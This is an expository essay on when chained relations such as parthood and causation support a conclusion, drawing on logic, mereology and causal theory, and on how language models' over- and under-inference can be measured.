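# Overgeneralized relational inference in language models: parts, causes, regulation and what formal ontology explains

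## What does it mean for relations to compose, and what counts as inferring too much?

Overgeneralized relational inference is the error of combining two statements about relations and drawing a conclusion they do not support. If Ines is taller than Jon and Jon is taller than Karl, then Ines is taller than Karl. But if Ines is a friend of Jon and Jon is a friend of Karl, it does not follow that Ines is a friend of Karl. The two arguments have the same grammar, but a reasoner who treats the second like the first has overgeneralized.

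The error is hardest to spot with relations that hold across a chain in many cases but not all. Parthood, causation and biological regulation are the main examples. Philosophers disagree about some of these relations, and the builders of biomedical databases have had to decide, relation by relation, which chains a computer may follow. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, now answer questions of the same form by predicting one word after another.

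### Relations and transitivity

A property, such as being black, belongs to a single thing, while a binary relation holds between one thing and another, as when a cat is on top of a mat. For many relations, the order matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relations* (2016) notes that if Antony is married to Cleopatra, then Cleopatra is married to Antony, whereas one person can love another without being loved back. Logicians write xRy for "x has the relation R to y", and yRx is generally a different statement.

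The University of Oxford's *Tutorial Eight*, part of a course in elementary logic, explains transitivity with a picture. Draw a dot for each thing and an arrow from x to y whenever xRy. An arrow from x to y followed by an arrow from y to z makes a "broken journey", and an arrow straight from x to z is a "short cut". A relation is transitive if every broken journey has a short cut, as with "taller than". It is intransitive if no broken journey has one, as with "mother of": the mother of your mother is your grandmother and cannot also be your mother. It is non-transitive if some broken journeys have short cuts and others lack them, as with "friend of". (Some writers use "intransitive" for any relation that is not transitive, which blurs the difference between mothers and friends.)

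"Brother or sister of" is not transitive, though it looks it. Transitivity has to hold for every chain, including those that return to their starting point. John is a sibling of Mary and Mary is a sibling of John, so if the relation were transitive, John would be his own sibling, which he is not.

From two links of "taller than", a careful reasoner should conclude that the relation also holds between the first and last person. With "mother of", the reasoner should conclude that it does not hold. Two links of "friend of" support neither conclusion, so the right answer is that the premises leave the matter open. A test that offers only "yes" and "no" therefore needs careful wording. If the question is "Does it follow that Ines is a friend of Karl?", the answer is no. If the question is "Is Ines a friend of Karl?", both "yes" and "no" go beyond the premises.

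A relation can also pass the test for transitivity because there are no cases to test. "Husband of" counts as transitive where no husband has a husband, since A is then never the husband of B while B is the husband of C. The same holds for a database of friendships that happens to contain no friend of a friend. Finding no exceptions in a set of records therefore doesn't justify extending the pattern to new cases, which requires a rule that excludes exceptions.

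### Composition

Transitivity concerns a relation followed by itself, but much everyday reasoning mixes relations. Rosa is a sister of Tom and Tom is a parent of Lea, so Rosa is Lea's aunt. Russell (1903), in *The Principles of Mathematics*, called what results from such a chain the relative product of the two relations. With R;S standing for "R, then S", the definition is:

x (R;S) z if and only if there is some y such that xRy and ySz.

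Transitivity is then a special case. R is transitive when R;R lies wholly inside R, so every pair linked through a middle term also has a direct link. R is intransitive when R;R and R share no pairs, and non-transitive when R;R lies only partly inside R. The word is older than this notation. In *The Logic of Relations*, Merrill (1990) notes that Russell credited the nineteenth-century logician Augustus De Morgan with the first use of "transitive" in this sense.

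The order of the two relations can change the result. A parent's sister is an aunt, but a sister's parent is usually one's own parent, though possibly only a step-parent if the sister is a half-sister. In another example, from Russell, the father of a man's wife is his father-in-law, while his father's wife is his mother or step-mother.

The chain in that example narrows the possibilities to two but doesn't determine which one holds, so concluding "mother" infers too much, even though the conclusion is often true. For systems with a fixed set of relations, researchers collect such results in a composition table, which *Relational reasoning in the Region Connection Calculus* (Li, Li and Ying, 2003) describes as a mapping from each pair of relations to a set of relations.

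Any two relations have a relative product in Russell's sense, which holds between x and z when the first relation links x to some y and the second links that y to z. For practical reasoning, the composition of two relations is the more informative relation, if there is one, that must then hold between x and z. For example, "sister of" followed by "parent of" composes to "aunt of", while "friend of" followed by "friend of" gives only "friend of a friend".

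The relation word alone does not always determine what follows. In *Against Logical Form*, Johnson-Laird (2010) gives the premises that Cate is taller than Belle and that Belle was taller than Alice. It does not follow that Cate is taller than Alice, since Alice may have grown in the meantime. He also considers "to the right of", which is transitive along one side of a long table. At a small round table, the person two places to your right may be sitting opposite you. At a somewhat larger round table, the relation carries over for three neighbours but fails for four. Johnson-Laird concludes that no relational term, including "taller than", is transitive in every use. One can avoid that conclusion, but someone then has to specify the times and seating in the definition of the relation.

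### Formal ontology

Formal ontology is the study and explicit definition of the kinds of things there are and the relations between them. In philosophy, Smith (2003), in *Ontology*, describes ontology as the science of what is, covering the kinds of objects and events in every area of reality, their properties and their relations. In computing, an ontology is something people build. Guarino (1998), in *Formal Ontology and Information Systems*, defined it as a specific vocabulary together with explicit assumptions about the intended meaning of its words, usually written as logical axioms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems*, computer scientists care less about what ultimately exists than about what one assumes to exist in some domain for some computational purpose.

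An ontology might contain the axiom that parthood is transitive. Given that a piston is part of an engine and the engine is part of a car, a reasoning program can then derive that the piston is part of the car, and can repeat this step along a chain of any length. Without this axiom, or another that yields the same result, the program must treat that conclusion as unknown. The ontology's builders decide in advance which chains support a conclusion, and anyone can inspect their decision.

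Chaining relations safely takes more than a shared vocabulary. Guarino points out that two systems can use the same words and still not agree, because their builders understood the domain differently. Suppose one hospital's database uses "part of" for physical containment and another's uses it for membership of a functional system. Each may be consistent on its own, but a chain of inferences that runs from one to the other may lead to a false conclusion. Statements about kinds of things, such as "the nucleus is part of the cell", also need a rule for how to read them before they can be chained safely.

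### Over-inference, under-inference and accuracy

Many tests of language models consist of multi-hop questions, which require joining two or more facts. To answer "Who was the mother of the author of *Frankenstein*?", for example, a model has to get from the novel to Mary Shelley and from her to Mary Wollstonecraft. If the model answers immediately, it must take both steps in its internal computation before it produces the first word of the answer. If it writes out its steps, it writes "Mary Shelley" first and then predicts the rest from text that includes her name.

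A chain of relations is licensed if the stated conclusion follows from it under the definitions in force. Over-inference is drawing a conclusion stronger than the chain licenses, and under-inference is failing to draw one that it licenses. The false-alarm rate measures over-inference as the share of unlicensed chains for which the model accepts the conclusion. The miss rate measures under-inference as the share of licensed chains for which the model does not accept the conclusion.

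Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, mixes the two. Suppose a test has 50 licensed and 50 unlicensed chains, and the question for each is whether the conclusion follows.

| Invented model | "Yes" to licensed chains | "Yes" to unlicensed chains | Accuracy | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, always "yes" | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| B, always "no" | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
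| C | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 70% | 10% | 50% |
| D | 25 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 70% | 50% | 10% |

Models A and B have the same accuracy but opposite faults. Models C and D are more realistic. A developer who knew only that both scored 70% would not know that C needs to become more cautious and D less cautious. An instruction to "conclude only what strictly follows" might improve C but make D worse.

The mix of questions also affects the score. If 90 of the 100 chains were licensed, model A would score 90% without reading any of them. In the extreme case, a test contains only chains that settle the question. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments of this type on 11 openly available models with roughly 600 million to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each prompt stated two relationships among three entities, and the question was about a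 relationship that those two determined. The 14 settings included family trees, age comparisons and biological interactions. Sufficiently large models answered reliably in most settings, and could also do so with unfamiliar names. This is good evidence against widespread under-inference on short chains, but it is little evidence about over-inference, because no prompt left the answer open.

### Which standard makes an answer wrong?

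Counting false alarms requires a standard for deciding which chains of relations do not support an inference. That standard may be a stated definition, ordinary usage or a philosophical theory of the relation, and these can conflict.

Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, worked from a stated definition. They trained a small model on examples such as "X1 causes X2. X2 causes X3. Does X1 cause X3? Yes." The "yes" rests on a technical account of causation. X is causally irrelevant to Y, with certain other variables Z held fixed, if no intervention on X changes the probability of Y. The authors add an assumption of stability: whatever is irrelevant in the causal model stays irrelevant under every probability distribution that the model allows, and so cannot be an accident of particular numbers. They then confine themselves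 to cases in which the following axiom holds, where the arrow means "is causally relevant to":

if X → A given Z, and A → Y given Z, then X → Y given Z.

Within those limits "yes" is correct, and a model that replied "not necessarily" would lose marks.

Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, also treat "causes" as transitive. In their example, sunlight causes photosynthesis and photosynthesis causes oxygen, so sunlight causes oxygen. They equate this kind of inference with deciding whether a path of arrows leads from one point in a diagram to another, and they train models on such diagrams.

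Both studies include questions whose correct answer is "no", so one could compute a false-alarm rate from either. But neither data set contains an unbroken causal chain whose conclusion fails, because the definition rules such a chain out. In Vashishtha and colleagues' data, the answer is "no" when the question runs against the arrows (does X3 cause X1?) or when a reversed arrow interrupts the path. Roy and Saparov use reversed and unconnected pairs. A model could therefore avoid every false alarm on these questions and still accept every doubtful causal chain in ordinary English.

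Ordinary usage is a looser standard, and it is not the same as what most people answer. Johnson-Laird reports experiments, carried out with Geoffrey Goodwin, in which people learned that Ann is a blood relative of Beth and Beth is a blood relative of Chris. Many concluded that Ann is a blood relative of Chris. An answer key built from majority opinion would have marked this as correct, but it doesn't follow from the meaning of "blood relative", because Ann may be Beth's mother and Chris Beth's father. The same participants did not make this kind of inference with "loves", so they were not chaining every relation that fit the pattern. Johnson-Laird attributes the error to people picturing a typical case, such as three siblings, and overlooking the exceptions. A reminder about marriage made the error less common, which suggests that the participants understood the term but had failed to think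 of the counterexample.

A philosophical theory may override both the definition and the usage. On some theories, causation is not transitive, so a cause of B need not be a cause of what B causes. Suppose a model reads "A causes B, and B causes C" and replies that A causes C. The reply is correct under Vashishtha and colleagues' answer key but an over-inference under a theory that rejects transitivity. An ordinary speaker would probably want to know what A, B and C are before judging it.

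Others can check a stated definition, but it can still differ from what its writers meant. As Guarino explains, a set of axioms only approximates the intended meaning of a vocabulary and generally allows interpretations that its builders did not intend. An ontology may therefore lack the axiom for a chain of relations that every specialist would accept. A model that draws the conclusion then over-infers by the ontology's rules, even though its conclusion is true.

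## When is a part of a part also a part of the whole?

Most formal theories of parts answer "always", because they take the transitivity of parthood as an axiom. Philosophers call the study of such theories mereology, from the Greek word for "part". The Polish logician Stanisław Leśniewski began to work out an exact theory in 1916, and the subject became a central one for philosophers after Henry Leonard and Nelson Goodman published their own version in 1940. With Pxy for "x is part of y", the axiom is:

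if Pxy and Pyz, then Pxz, whatever x, y and z are.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mereology* (2003), most theories pair transitivity with two other principles, that everything is part of itself and that two distinct things cannot be part of each other. Counting a thing as part of itself is a convention, much as every number is less than or equal to itself. A part other than the whole thing is called a "proper" part. Varzi (2006) points out in *A Note on the Transitivity of Parthood* that in standard models, parthood has the same structure as inclusion among sets, where a subset of a set's subset is also a subset of that set.

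Ordinary speech fits the axiom less well. A handle is part of a door and the door is part of a house, but it sounds wrong to call the handle a part of the house. A nucleus is part of a cell and the cell is part of an organ, yet biologists do not usually count the nucleus among the parts of the organ. An arm is part of a musician and the musician is part of an orchestra, but no orchestra has arms among its parts. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher raised the case of the cell in 1955. The linguist John Lyons discussed the door handle in 1977, next to a chain that does hold: a cuff is part of a sleeve and the sleeve is part of a jacket, and people readily call the cuff a part of the jacket too. The orchestra comes from a 1993 paper on data modelling by Renate Motschnig-Pitrik. (Varzi credits the first two examples the other way round.)

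If these verdicts are right, a program that applies the axiom to every use of "part" infers too much. Otherwise the conclusion does follow, and anyone who rejects it infers too little.

### Six relations under one word

Winston, Chaffin and Herrmann (1987), in *A Taxonomy of Part-Whole Relations*, traced the failures to the word "part", which they thought English speakers use for six different relations. Three features distinguish these relations. A part is functional if its position in the whole supports its role there. It is homeomerous if it is the same kind of thing as the whole, as a slice of pie is pie. It is separable if one could in principle detach it.

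| Relation | Example | Functional | Homeomerous | Separable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component of an object | handle, cup | yes | no | yes |
| Member of a collection | tree, forest | no | no | yes |
| Portion of a mass | slice, pie | no | yes | yes |
| Stuff of an object | steel, bike | no | no | no |
| Feature of an activity | paying, shopping | yes | no | no |
| Place in an area | Everglades, Florida | no | yes | no |

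On this account, a part of a part is also a part of the whole as long as "part" keeps one sense throughout, and the inference fails when the senses mix. Simpson's finger is a component of his hand and the hand is a component of his body, so the finger is a component of his body. Simpson is also a member of the Philosophy Department, but his arm is neither a member nor a component of it. Trees are partly cellulose and are members of forests, but cellulose is not part of forests. A tree is a member of the Black Forest, which is a place in Germany, but the tree is neither a member of Germany nor a place in it. The inference would also fail for a branch, which is a component of a tree that is a member of a forest.

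Six relations make fifteen mixed pairs, and Winston and colleagues give an invalid argument for each. They rely on their own judgments of validity, some of which are debatable. For instance, they hold that a refrigerator is part of the kitchen but not of the house, though a landlord might count it as part of the house in an inventory.

They also consider chains that start with parthood and continue with another relation. If a wheel is part of a bike and the bike is in the garage, then the wheel is in the garage but not part of it. Under their rule, the conclusion may contain only the elements of meaning that both premises share. Parthood requires inclusion and some connection between part and whole, but being in a place requires only inclusion, so only inclusion carries over to the conclusion. The composition of "part of" followed by "in" is therefore "in".

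The door handle is harder to explain this way, because the handle seems to be a component of the door and the door a component of the house. Winston and colleagues discuss two explanations by the linguist D. A. Cruse. One is that the handle has a limited functional domain, since it moves the door and not the house. They reject this because a Venturi valve does not operate the whole car either, yet they accept that it is part of the carburettor and therefore of the car. Cruse's other explanation is that people may think of the door as attached to the house, and transitivity stops at an attachment. Winston and colleagues agree, and add that the inference is acceptable if one thinks of the handle and the door as components. They give a similar explanation for why "fingers are part of the arm" sounds odd, even though fingers are part of the hand and the hand is part of the arm. The sentence suggests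 a deformity, because fingers are not attached directly to arms.

However, the rule about fixed and mixed senses fails in both directions. Vieu and Aurnague (2007), in *Part-of relations, functionality and dependence*, give an example of a chain that fails even though the sense stays fixed. Texas is a member of the United States and the United States is a member of the United Nations, but Texas is not a member of the United Nations. They also describe a mixed chain that holds. If Marguerite the cow is a member of a farmer's herd, and that herd is a sub-collection of all the cows in the village, then Marguerite is one of the village's cows.

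### Johansson's hidden third term

In *On the Transitivity of the Parthood Relations*, Johansson accepts that a change in the sense of "part" explains why a musician's arm is not part of the orchestra. But he gives an example in which no change of sense is possible. If x is a "60% part" of y, meaning that it takes up 60% of y's volume, and y is a 60% part of z, then x takes up only 36% of z's volume. The relation is therefore intransitive in the strict sense, since x is never a 60% part of z.

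He explains that such phrases seem to relate two things but implicitly refer to a third. A handle is a functional part of a door only if it lies within the door, the door is a functional unit, and the handle acts on something that matters to how the door works. Here it acts on the panel, which it makes easier to move. The door is a functional part of the house because it makes a hole in the wall easy to open and close. For the handle to be a functional part of the house too, it would have to act directly on the wall, and it does not. The same reasoning applies in biology. Heart cells make the heart tissue contract, and the heart pumps blood through the circulatory system, but a heart cell does not pump blood.

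In organizations, the hidden third thing is a rule. A player belongs to a football club under the club's membership rules, and the club belongs to a national association under the association's rules, which may admit only clubs, not players. Similarly, a platoon is a direct part of a company and the company is a direct part of a battalion, but the platoon is not a direct part of the battalion. The word "direct" matters because Johansson grants that "indirect functional part" is much more plausibly transitive.

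He concludes that every parthood relation that truly holds between two things is transitive. The ones that are not transitive involve at least three things, so the axioms of mereology do not apply to them.

### Parthood with a condition added

Varzi accepts most of this analysis of the handle but draws a different conclusion. He defends an older reply, which Peter Simons gave in 1987 and Varzi and Roberto Casati gave in 1999. On their view, "part" has one broad sense, which is transitive, and many narrower senses, each formed by adding a condition. The handle is part of the house in the broad sense. It contributes to the house's mass and shape, occupies some of its space, and would be destroyed along with it. When people deny that the handle is part of the house, they mean that it is not a functional part. Similarly, the arm is not a direct part of the orchestra, and the nucleus is not a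 part that biologists single out when they describe the organ.

Parthood plus a further condition is restricted parthood. Whether it carries over depends on the kind of condition.

Suppose first that the condition describes the part alone, as in "metal part". With Mx for "x is made of metal", the inference is:

(Pxy and Mx) and (Pyz and My), therefore (Pxz and Mx).

This inference is valid because Pxz follows from Pxy and Pyz by the transitivity axiom, and Mx is already a premise. If a screw is a metal part of a lock and the lock is a metal part of a door, then the screw is a metal part of the door.

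Now suppose that the condition relates the part to the whole. With Fxy for that relation, the inference is:

(Pxy and Fxy) and (Pyz and Fyz), therefore (Pxz and Fxz).

Pxz follows as before, but Fxz does not. In the premises, F relates x to y and y to z, but the axiom concerns only P, so it does not imply that F relates x to z. The inference would be valid if F were also transitive. "Has 60% of the volume of" is not transitive, which explains Johansson's percentages.

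For the handle, Varzi takes Fxy to mean that x makes something happen to some object w, and that this is relevant to x's function in relation to y. Let x be the handle, y the door and z the house. Fxy is true because the handle moves the panel, and Fyz is true because the door opens and closes a gap in the wall. Pxz is also true, because the handle lies within the door and the door within the house. But Fxz is false, because the handle has no function of its own in relation to the house. One could object that the handle helps people get into the house, which shows why Johansson insists on direct functional parthood. If we set that objection aside, both premises are true and the conclusion is false, but the axiom about P is unaffected.

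The two philosophers still disagree about the panel. Johansson treats "functional part of" as a kind of relative product, like "aunt of", and therefore as a relation between three things. Varzi replies that in a relative product the third thing links the other two, as a parent links a child to an aunt, but the panel does not link the handle to the door. He argues that the definition of F only requires some such object to exist, and that the relation it defines holds between two things. This dispute about logical form makes little difference to which conclusions a reasoner may draw. On both accounts the handle is a spatial part of the house, but it does not follow that the handle is a direct functional part of it.

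Johansson also raises an objection of principle, that a specific concept should inherit the properties of the more general concept that covers it. For example, whatever is true of red must be true of light red. If functional parthood is a specific kind of parthood, and parthood is transitive, then functional parthood should be transitive too.

Varzi answers that a specific concept inherits the properties of the things that fall under the general one, but need not inherit the properties of the general concept itself. If every red object were round, every light red object would be round. But "tall" is vague, and "one metre tall" is not. Transitivity is a property of a whole relation, not of any single pair of things in it, so a narrower relation can lack it, which answers the objection as Johansson put it. In the picture of dots and arrows, restricting a relation means erasing some of its arrows.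 If one erases the arrow from handle to house and keeps those from handle to door and from door to house, each remaining arrow still joins a part to a whole, but the relation is no longer transitive. Mereology already contains a similar case, since everything is a part of itself but nothing is a proper part of itself.

A more serious worry is that this defence may be too easy. Whenever a chain of parts seems to fail, a defender can reply that speakers had a restricted sense in mind, and then no example from ordinary language could count against the axiom. The defender therefore needs independent evidence that the broad relation is present. For the handle there is plenty, such as its mass and the space it takes up inside the house. The orchestra is less clear, because many philosophers do not regard groups as wholes made of their members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites several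 who argue that a player is not strictly part of a team, because it would be absurd for the player's fingers to be part of it. The axiom holds on either view, since either the arm is a remote part of the orchestra or the musician was never part of it in the relevant sense.

### When functional parts carry over

Varzi's argument shows that functional parthood can fail to be transitive, but many functional chains hold, including Lyons's jacket. Vieu and Aurnague distinguish the chains that hold from those that fail by using dependence between types of thing. One type depends on another if nothing can function as the first unless something else is functioning as the second. A carburettor works as a carburettor only if some engine is working, and an engine works as an engine only if some machine is. Since a car is a machine, these dependences link the carburettor to the car and make it a functional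 part of the car. The same reasoning applies to cuffs, sleeves and garments.

A handle depends only on some object that people can move or use by hand, such as a door, a bag or a knife. A door depends in turn on a wall, a building, a cupboard or the like, but bags and knives do not. We therefore cannot infer anything about the handle's role in the house from what the handle depends on.

Dependence can also run from the whole to the part. An atom needs electrons and a molecule needs atoms, so an electron is a functional part of a molecule. If the two dependences run in opposite directions, the inference fails. Vieu and Aurnague class the nucleus as dependent on the cell, and the heart as dependent on its cells. Both therefore depend on cells, but it does not follow that either depends on the other, which fits Rescher's verdict on nuclei and organs.

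On this theory, the choice of words can change the answer even when the objects stay the same. "The house has a handle" brings to mind a toy house with a carrying handle, but "the house has a door-handle" is fine because the longer word names the door, which connects the handle to the house. Wording may also explain why Vieu and Aurnague find "this valve is part of the car" barely acceptable, whereas Winston and colleagues accept the chain from a Venturi valve to the car. The more specific name may help people see what the valve is for.

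The theory predicts that a finger is a functional part of the arm, which still sounds awkward. Vieu and Aurnague suggest that "arm" sometimes means the whole limb and sometimes only the stretch between shoulder and wrist. They also leave "functioning as" undefined and admit that their notion of function may be too weak. Toyoshima, Barton and Ethier (2020), in *Functional Parthood*, propose to fill in that notion by treating functions as dispositions and asking when one disposition is part of another. They aim to represent the many layers of biological systems, but so far they have only sketched the project.

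### Doubts about the axiom itself

Some philosophers think that the broad relation can also fail to carry over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes cases involving time travel and objects that are in two places at once. Another case comes from Bertrand Russell's view that a proposition contains the things it is about. If so, Mount Etna is part of the proposition that Etna is higher than Vesuvius, and by the axiom, so is every piece of solidified lava in Etna. Gottlob Frege thought this absurd and rejected Russell's theory. One could instead reject the axiom, or decide that "part of a proposition" uses "part" in yet another sense. Mass and location, which settled the case of the handle, don't help with propositions.

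Processes raise a similar difficulty. The philosopher Johanna Seibt's General Process Theory identifies processes by what they do, not where they happen, and its basic part relation between processes is non-transitive. In biology, Johansson quotes Stanley Salthe, who wrote in 1985 that a gene may be part of a cell without being part of the organism, and saw this as a consequence of describing nature in levels. A defender of transitivity would probably say that both writers are describing restricted parthood, because contribution is a relation between a process or gene and a particular whole. Seibt and Salthe could answer that no broader relation is useful for processes and levels.

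Logic alone does not require parthood to be transitive. Pietruszczak (2014), in *A General Concept of Being a Part of a Whole*, shows that one can define the sum of some objects, a basic notion of mereology, without assuming transitivity. Someone who rejects the axiom can therefore still have a workable theory of wholes. This does not show that the parts of houses, hearts and orchestras call for such a theory. For physical objects, the evidence favours Varzi's view that parthood is transitive, because the alleged exceptions disappear when one considers only what lies within what.

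### How to test a chain of parts

To check in practice whether a part of a part is also a part of the whole, one can replace "part" in each premise with a more exact phrase and see whether the phrase stays the same. LibreTexts' *Part Whole Relations*, a textbook chapter for ontology builders, poses the puzzle of a hand that is part of a musician who is part of an orchestra. The hand is a component of the musician, but the musician is a member of the orchestra. Because the sense of "part" changes, it does not follow that the hand is a component or a member of the orchestra.

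Even if the phrase stays the same, only some phrases carry over from part to whole. "Metal part" does, because being metal concerns the part alone. "Lies within" also does, although it relates the part to the whole. "Direct part" and "functional part" can fail to carry over. A question such as "Is the handle part of the house?" therefore has no single right answer until someone specifies which relation is meant, and the same is true when researchers ask a language model such questions.

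The test is most useful when the conclusion sounds true. Winston and colleagues give the example of a statue's head, where the statue is part of a museum's Etruscan collection. The head is a component of the statue, and the statue is a member of the collection. These premises don't show that the head is a member of the collection, though few people would object to calling it part of the collection. It would be a member only if the museum held it as a separate item, as it might if the head had broken off.

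## When is a cause of a cause also a cause of the effect?

A billiards player strikes ball A, which hits ball B, which knocks ball C into a pocket. It seems obvious that the shot made ball C drop. Halpern, in *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive*, thinks the first event also causes the last in most everyday causal chains. His evidence is introspection and an informal poll of colleagues, who struggled to think of a counterexample even after hearing that some exist. The philosopher Ned Hall wrote in 2000 that many people regard the transitivity of causation as "a bedrock datum".

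Broadbent (2010), in *Causes of causes*, rejects transitivity but takes seriously one argument for it, that causal links seem to combine to make one event a cause of another. Suppose Able throws a rock, the rock hits a bottle, and the bottle breaks. Able's throw broke the bottle because it made the rock hit the bottle and the impact broke it. If either link had been missing, we would not say that the throw broke the bottle. Touching is also non-transitive, but its links do not combine in this way. If one box touches a second and the second touches a third, whether the first touches the third is a separate fact about where the boxes are. Anyone who thinks that causation is non-transitive therefore has to explain why causal links so often combine.

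### Lewis's chains and the backup assassin

In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis defined causation so that it is transitive. He started from counterfactual dependence, in which an event E depends on an event C when both occurred and E would not have occurred without C. E can depend on D, and D on C, without E depending on C, so Lewis counted C as a cause of E whenever a chain of one or more dependences leads from C to E. Two chains joined end to end make a longer chain, so on this definition a cause of a cause is always a cause of the effect.

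*The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (Hitchcock, 2001) uses a backup assassin to explain what Lewis gained. A trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands by, ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The trainee's shot clearly caused the death, but the death does not depend on the shot, because the supervisor would have killed the victim anyway.

Structural equations make the case easier to follow. Each event gets a variable, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not, and each variable gets one equation that states how other variables fix its value. Let T stand for the trainee's shot, B for his bullet being in the air, S for the supervisor's shot and V for the victim's death:

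T = 1; B = T; S = not T; V = B or S.

These equations give B = 1, S = 0 and V = 1, which is what happened. To find out what would have happened without an event, we intervene by replacing its equation with the value 0, then solve again with the other equations unchanged. Setting T to 0 gives B = 0, S = 1 and V = 1, so the death does not depend on the trainee's shot.

Setting B to 0 represents the bullet vanishing in mid-air. An intervention changes only what comes later, so T is still 1 and S is still 0, and V becomes 0. The death therefore depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on the shot, so Lewis's definition correctly counts the shot as a cause of the death. This result holds only if we don't reason backwards from the missing bullet to the conclusion that the trainee must have held his fire, in which case the supervisor would have shot.

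Chains of dependence do not solve every problem of this kind. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's arrives. Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation*, points out that the shattering does not depend on any stage of her rock's flight, because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle anyway. No chain of dependence therefore connects her throw to the shattering, although her throw was plainly the cause.

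### A boulder, a dog bite and a railway switch

Lewis's definition also finds causes where there seem to be none. A boulder breaks loose and rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. Let F stand for the boulder's fall, D for the duck and L for the hiker's survival:

F = 1; D = F; L = (not F) or D.

Setting F to 0 gives D = 0, so the hiker's duck depends on the boulder's fall. Setting D to 0 while leaving F at 1 gives L = 0, so his survival depends on the duck. But with F at 0, the hiker does not duck and L is still 1, because there is no boulder to hit him. His survival therefore does not depend on the boulder's fall, and it would be absurd to say that the boulder saved his life.

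In the second case, which Michael McDermott published in 1995, a right-handed man plans to set off a bomb by pressing a button. A dog bites his right hand, so he presses the button with his left, and the bomb explodes. Let B be 1 if the dog bites. Let P be 0 if he does not press the button, 1 if he uses his right hand and 2 if he uses his left. E is the explosion:

B = 1; P = 1 + B; E = 1 if P is 1 or 2, and E = 0 if P is 0.

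Setting B to 0 changes P from 2 to 1, so the left-handed press depends on the bite. Setting P to 0 changes E to 0, so the explosion depends on the press. But the explosion does not depend on the bite, because when B is 0, P is 1 and the bomb still explodes. The bite can change which hand he uses, but the explosion depends only on whether he presses at all.

The third case comes from Hall. An engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the left-hand track instead of the right. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train reaches its destination either way. With W for the flip, L and R for travel on the left and right tracks, and A for the arrival:

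W = 1; L = W; R = not W; A = L or R.

Setting W to 0 gives L = 0, so travel on the left depends on the flip. If we set L to 0 and leave W at 1, as if the left-hand track had broken, R is still 0 and A becomes 0, so the arrival depends on travel on the left. But setting W to 0 also gives R = 1 and A = 1, so the arrival does not depend on the flip.

These equations are the same as those for the backup assassin, with different letters. The flip corresponds to the trainee's shot, the left-hand track to his bullet, and the right-hand track to the supervisor. Most people judge that the shot caused the death and that the flip did not cause the arrival, so something other than these equations must distinguish the two cases.

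Beckers and Vennekens, in *The Transitivity and Asymmetry of Actual Causation*, suggest that the difference is whether the backup could fail. A supervisor might miss or panic, and then the death would have depended on the trainee, whereas we assume that the right-hand track is sound. They test this idea by having the trainee flip a railway switch instead. The tracks rejoin, and the train kills a victim tied to the rails beyond. The victim would have died whichever way the switch pointed, and the flip no longer seems to be a cause of the death. They concede that judging whether a backup is reliable is partly subjective. A short description of a causal chain may therefore leave out the fact that determines whether the first event caused the last.

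### General causes and opposing paths

The cases so far concern particular events. General causal claims, such as "exercise increases appetite", can fail to chain for a reason that a little arithmetic makes plain. Suppose that raising X by one unit raises Y by 0.6 units, and that raising Y by one unit raises Z by 0.5 units:

Y = 0.6X + other influences; Z = 0.5Y + other influences.

If X affects Z only through Y, then raising X by one unit raises Z by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 units. Now add a direct path along which X lowers Z by 0.3:

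Z = 0.5Y − 0.3X + other influences.

The total effect of X on Z is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. Exercise might work like this if it made people hungrier, and so heavier, but also burned off exactly as much weight as the extra food added. Exercise would still cause hunger, and hunger would still cause weight gain, but a change in exercise would not change anyone's weight.

An exact balance may look like a coincidence, and the stability assumption behind Vashishtha and colleagues' answer key excludes coincidences of this kind. But opposing paths cause trouble without cancelling exactly. If the direct effect were −0.5, the total would be −0.2, and anyone who reasoned "X raises Y and Y raises Z, so X raises Z" would get the direction wrong. Some systems also balance opposing effects reliably. Halpern gives the example of body temperature. Hot weather raises it briefly, and the rise sets off a response that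 returns it to normal, but we would not say that the hot weather caused the normal temperature. (Opposing paths also occur in gene regulation.)

For causes that only change probabilities, *Probabilistic causality and the question of transitivity* (1983) contains a proof of a condition under which chains hold. A well-known condition of this type is screening off, which means that once we know whether Y occurred, learning about X tells us nothing more about the chance of Z. With P(Z | X) for the probability of Z given X, it then follows that:

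P(Z | X) − P(Z | not X) = [P(Y | X) − P(Y | not X)] × [P(Z | Y) − P(Z | not Y)].

If X makes Y more likely and Y makes Z more likely, both brackets are positive, so X makes Z more likely. For instance, if X raises the chance of Y from 20% to 80%, and Y raises the chance of Z from 20% to 70%, X raises the chance of Z by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, from 30% to 60%. If there were also a direct path from X to Z, Y would no longer screen off X from Z, and X might not make Z more likely.

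Even when causation does carry through a chain, the effect can weaken. Five links with an effect of 0.5 each give a total effect of about 0.03. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) describes a match that ignites a cask of rum on a ship. The fire destroys the ship, the loss ruins an insurance executive, and he kills himself. The law does not hold people causally responsible for such remote consequences. One explanation, from the legal philosopher Michael Moore, is that causation comes in degrees and weakens along the chain. Hall would answer that remote causes are still causes. In his view, the Big Bang is one of the causes of today's snowfall, even though nobody would mention it in a weather report. Broadbent notes that this reply does not help with the dog bite, which happened shortly before the explosion and is the most striking event in the story.

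### Keeping transitivity, and what it costs

The boulder, dog bite and switch examples count against transitivity only if each link is causal. The links count as causal on the assumption that dependence is sufficient for causation. In 2000 Hall gave up that assumption to save transitivity. The hiker's survival can then depend on ducking without being caused by it, in which case no causal chain runs from the boulder to the survival. But almost every theory in the tradition that Lewis started relies on the assumption, and Beckers and Vennekens report that Hall later abandoned his view.

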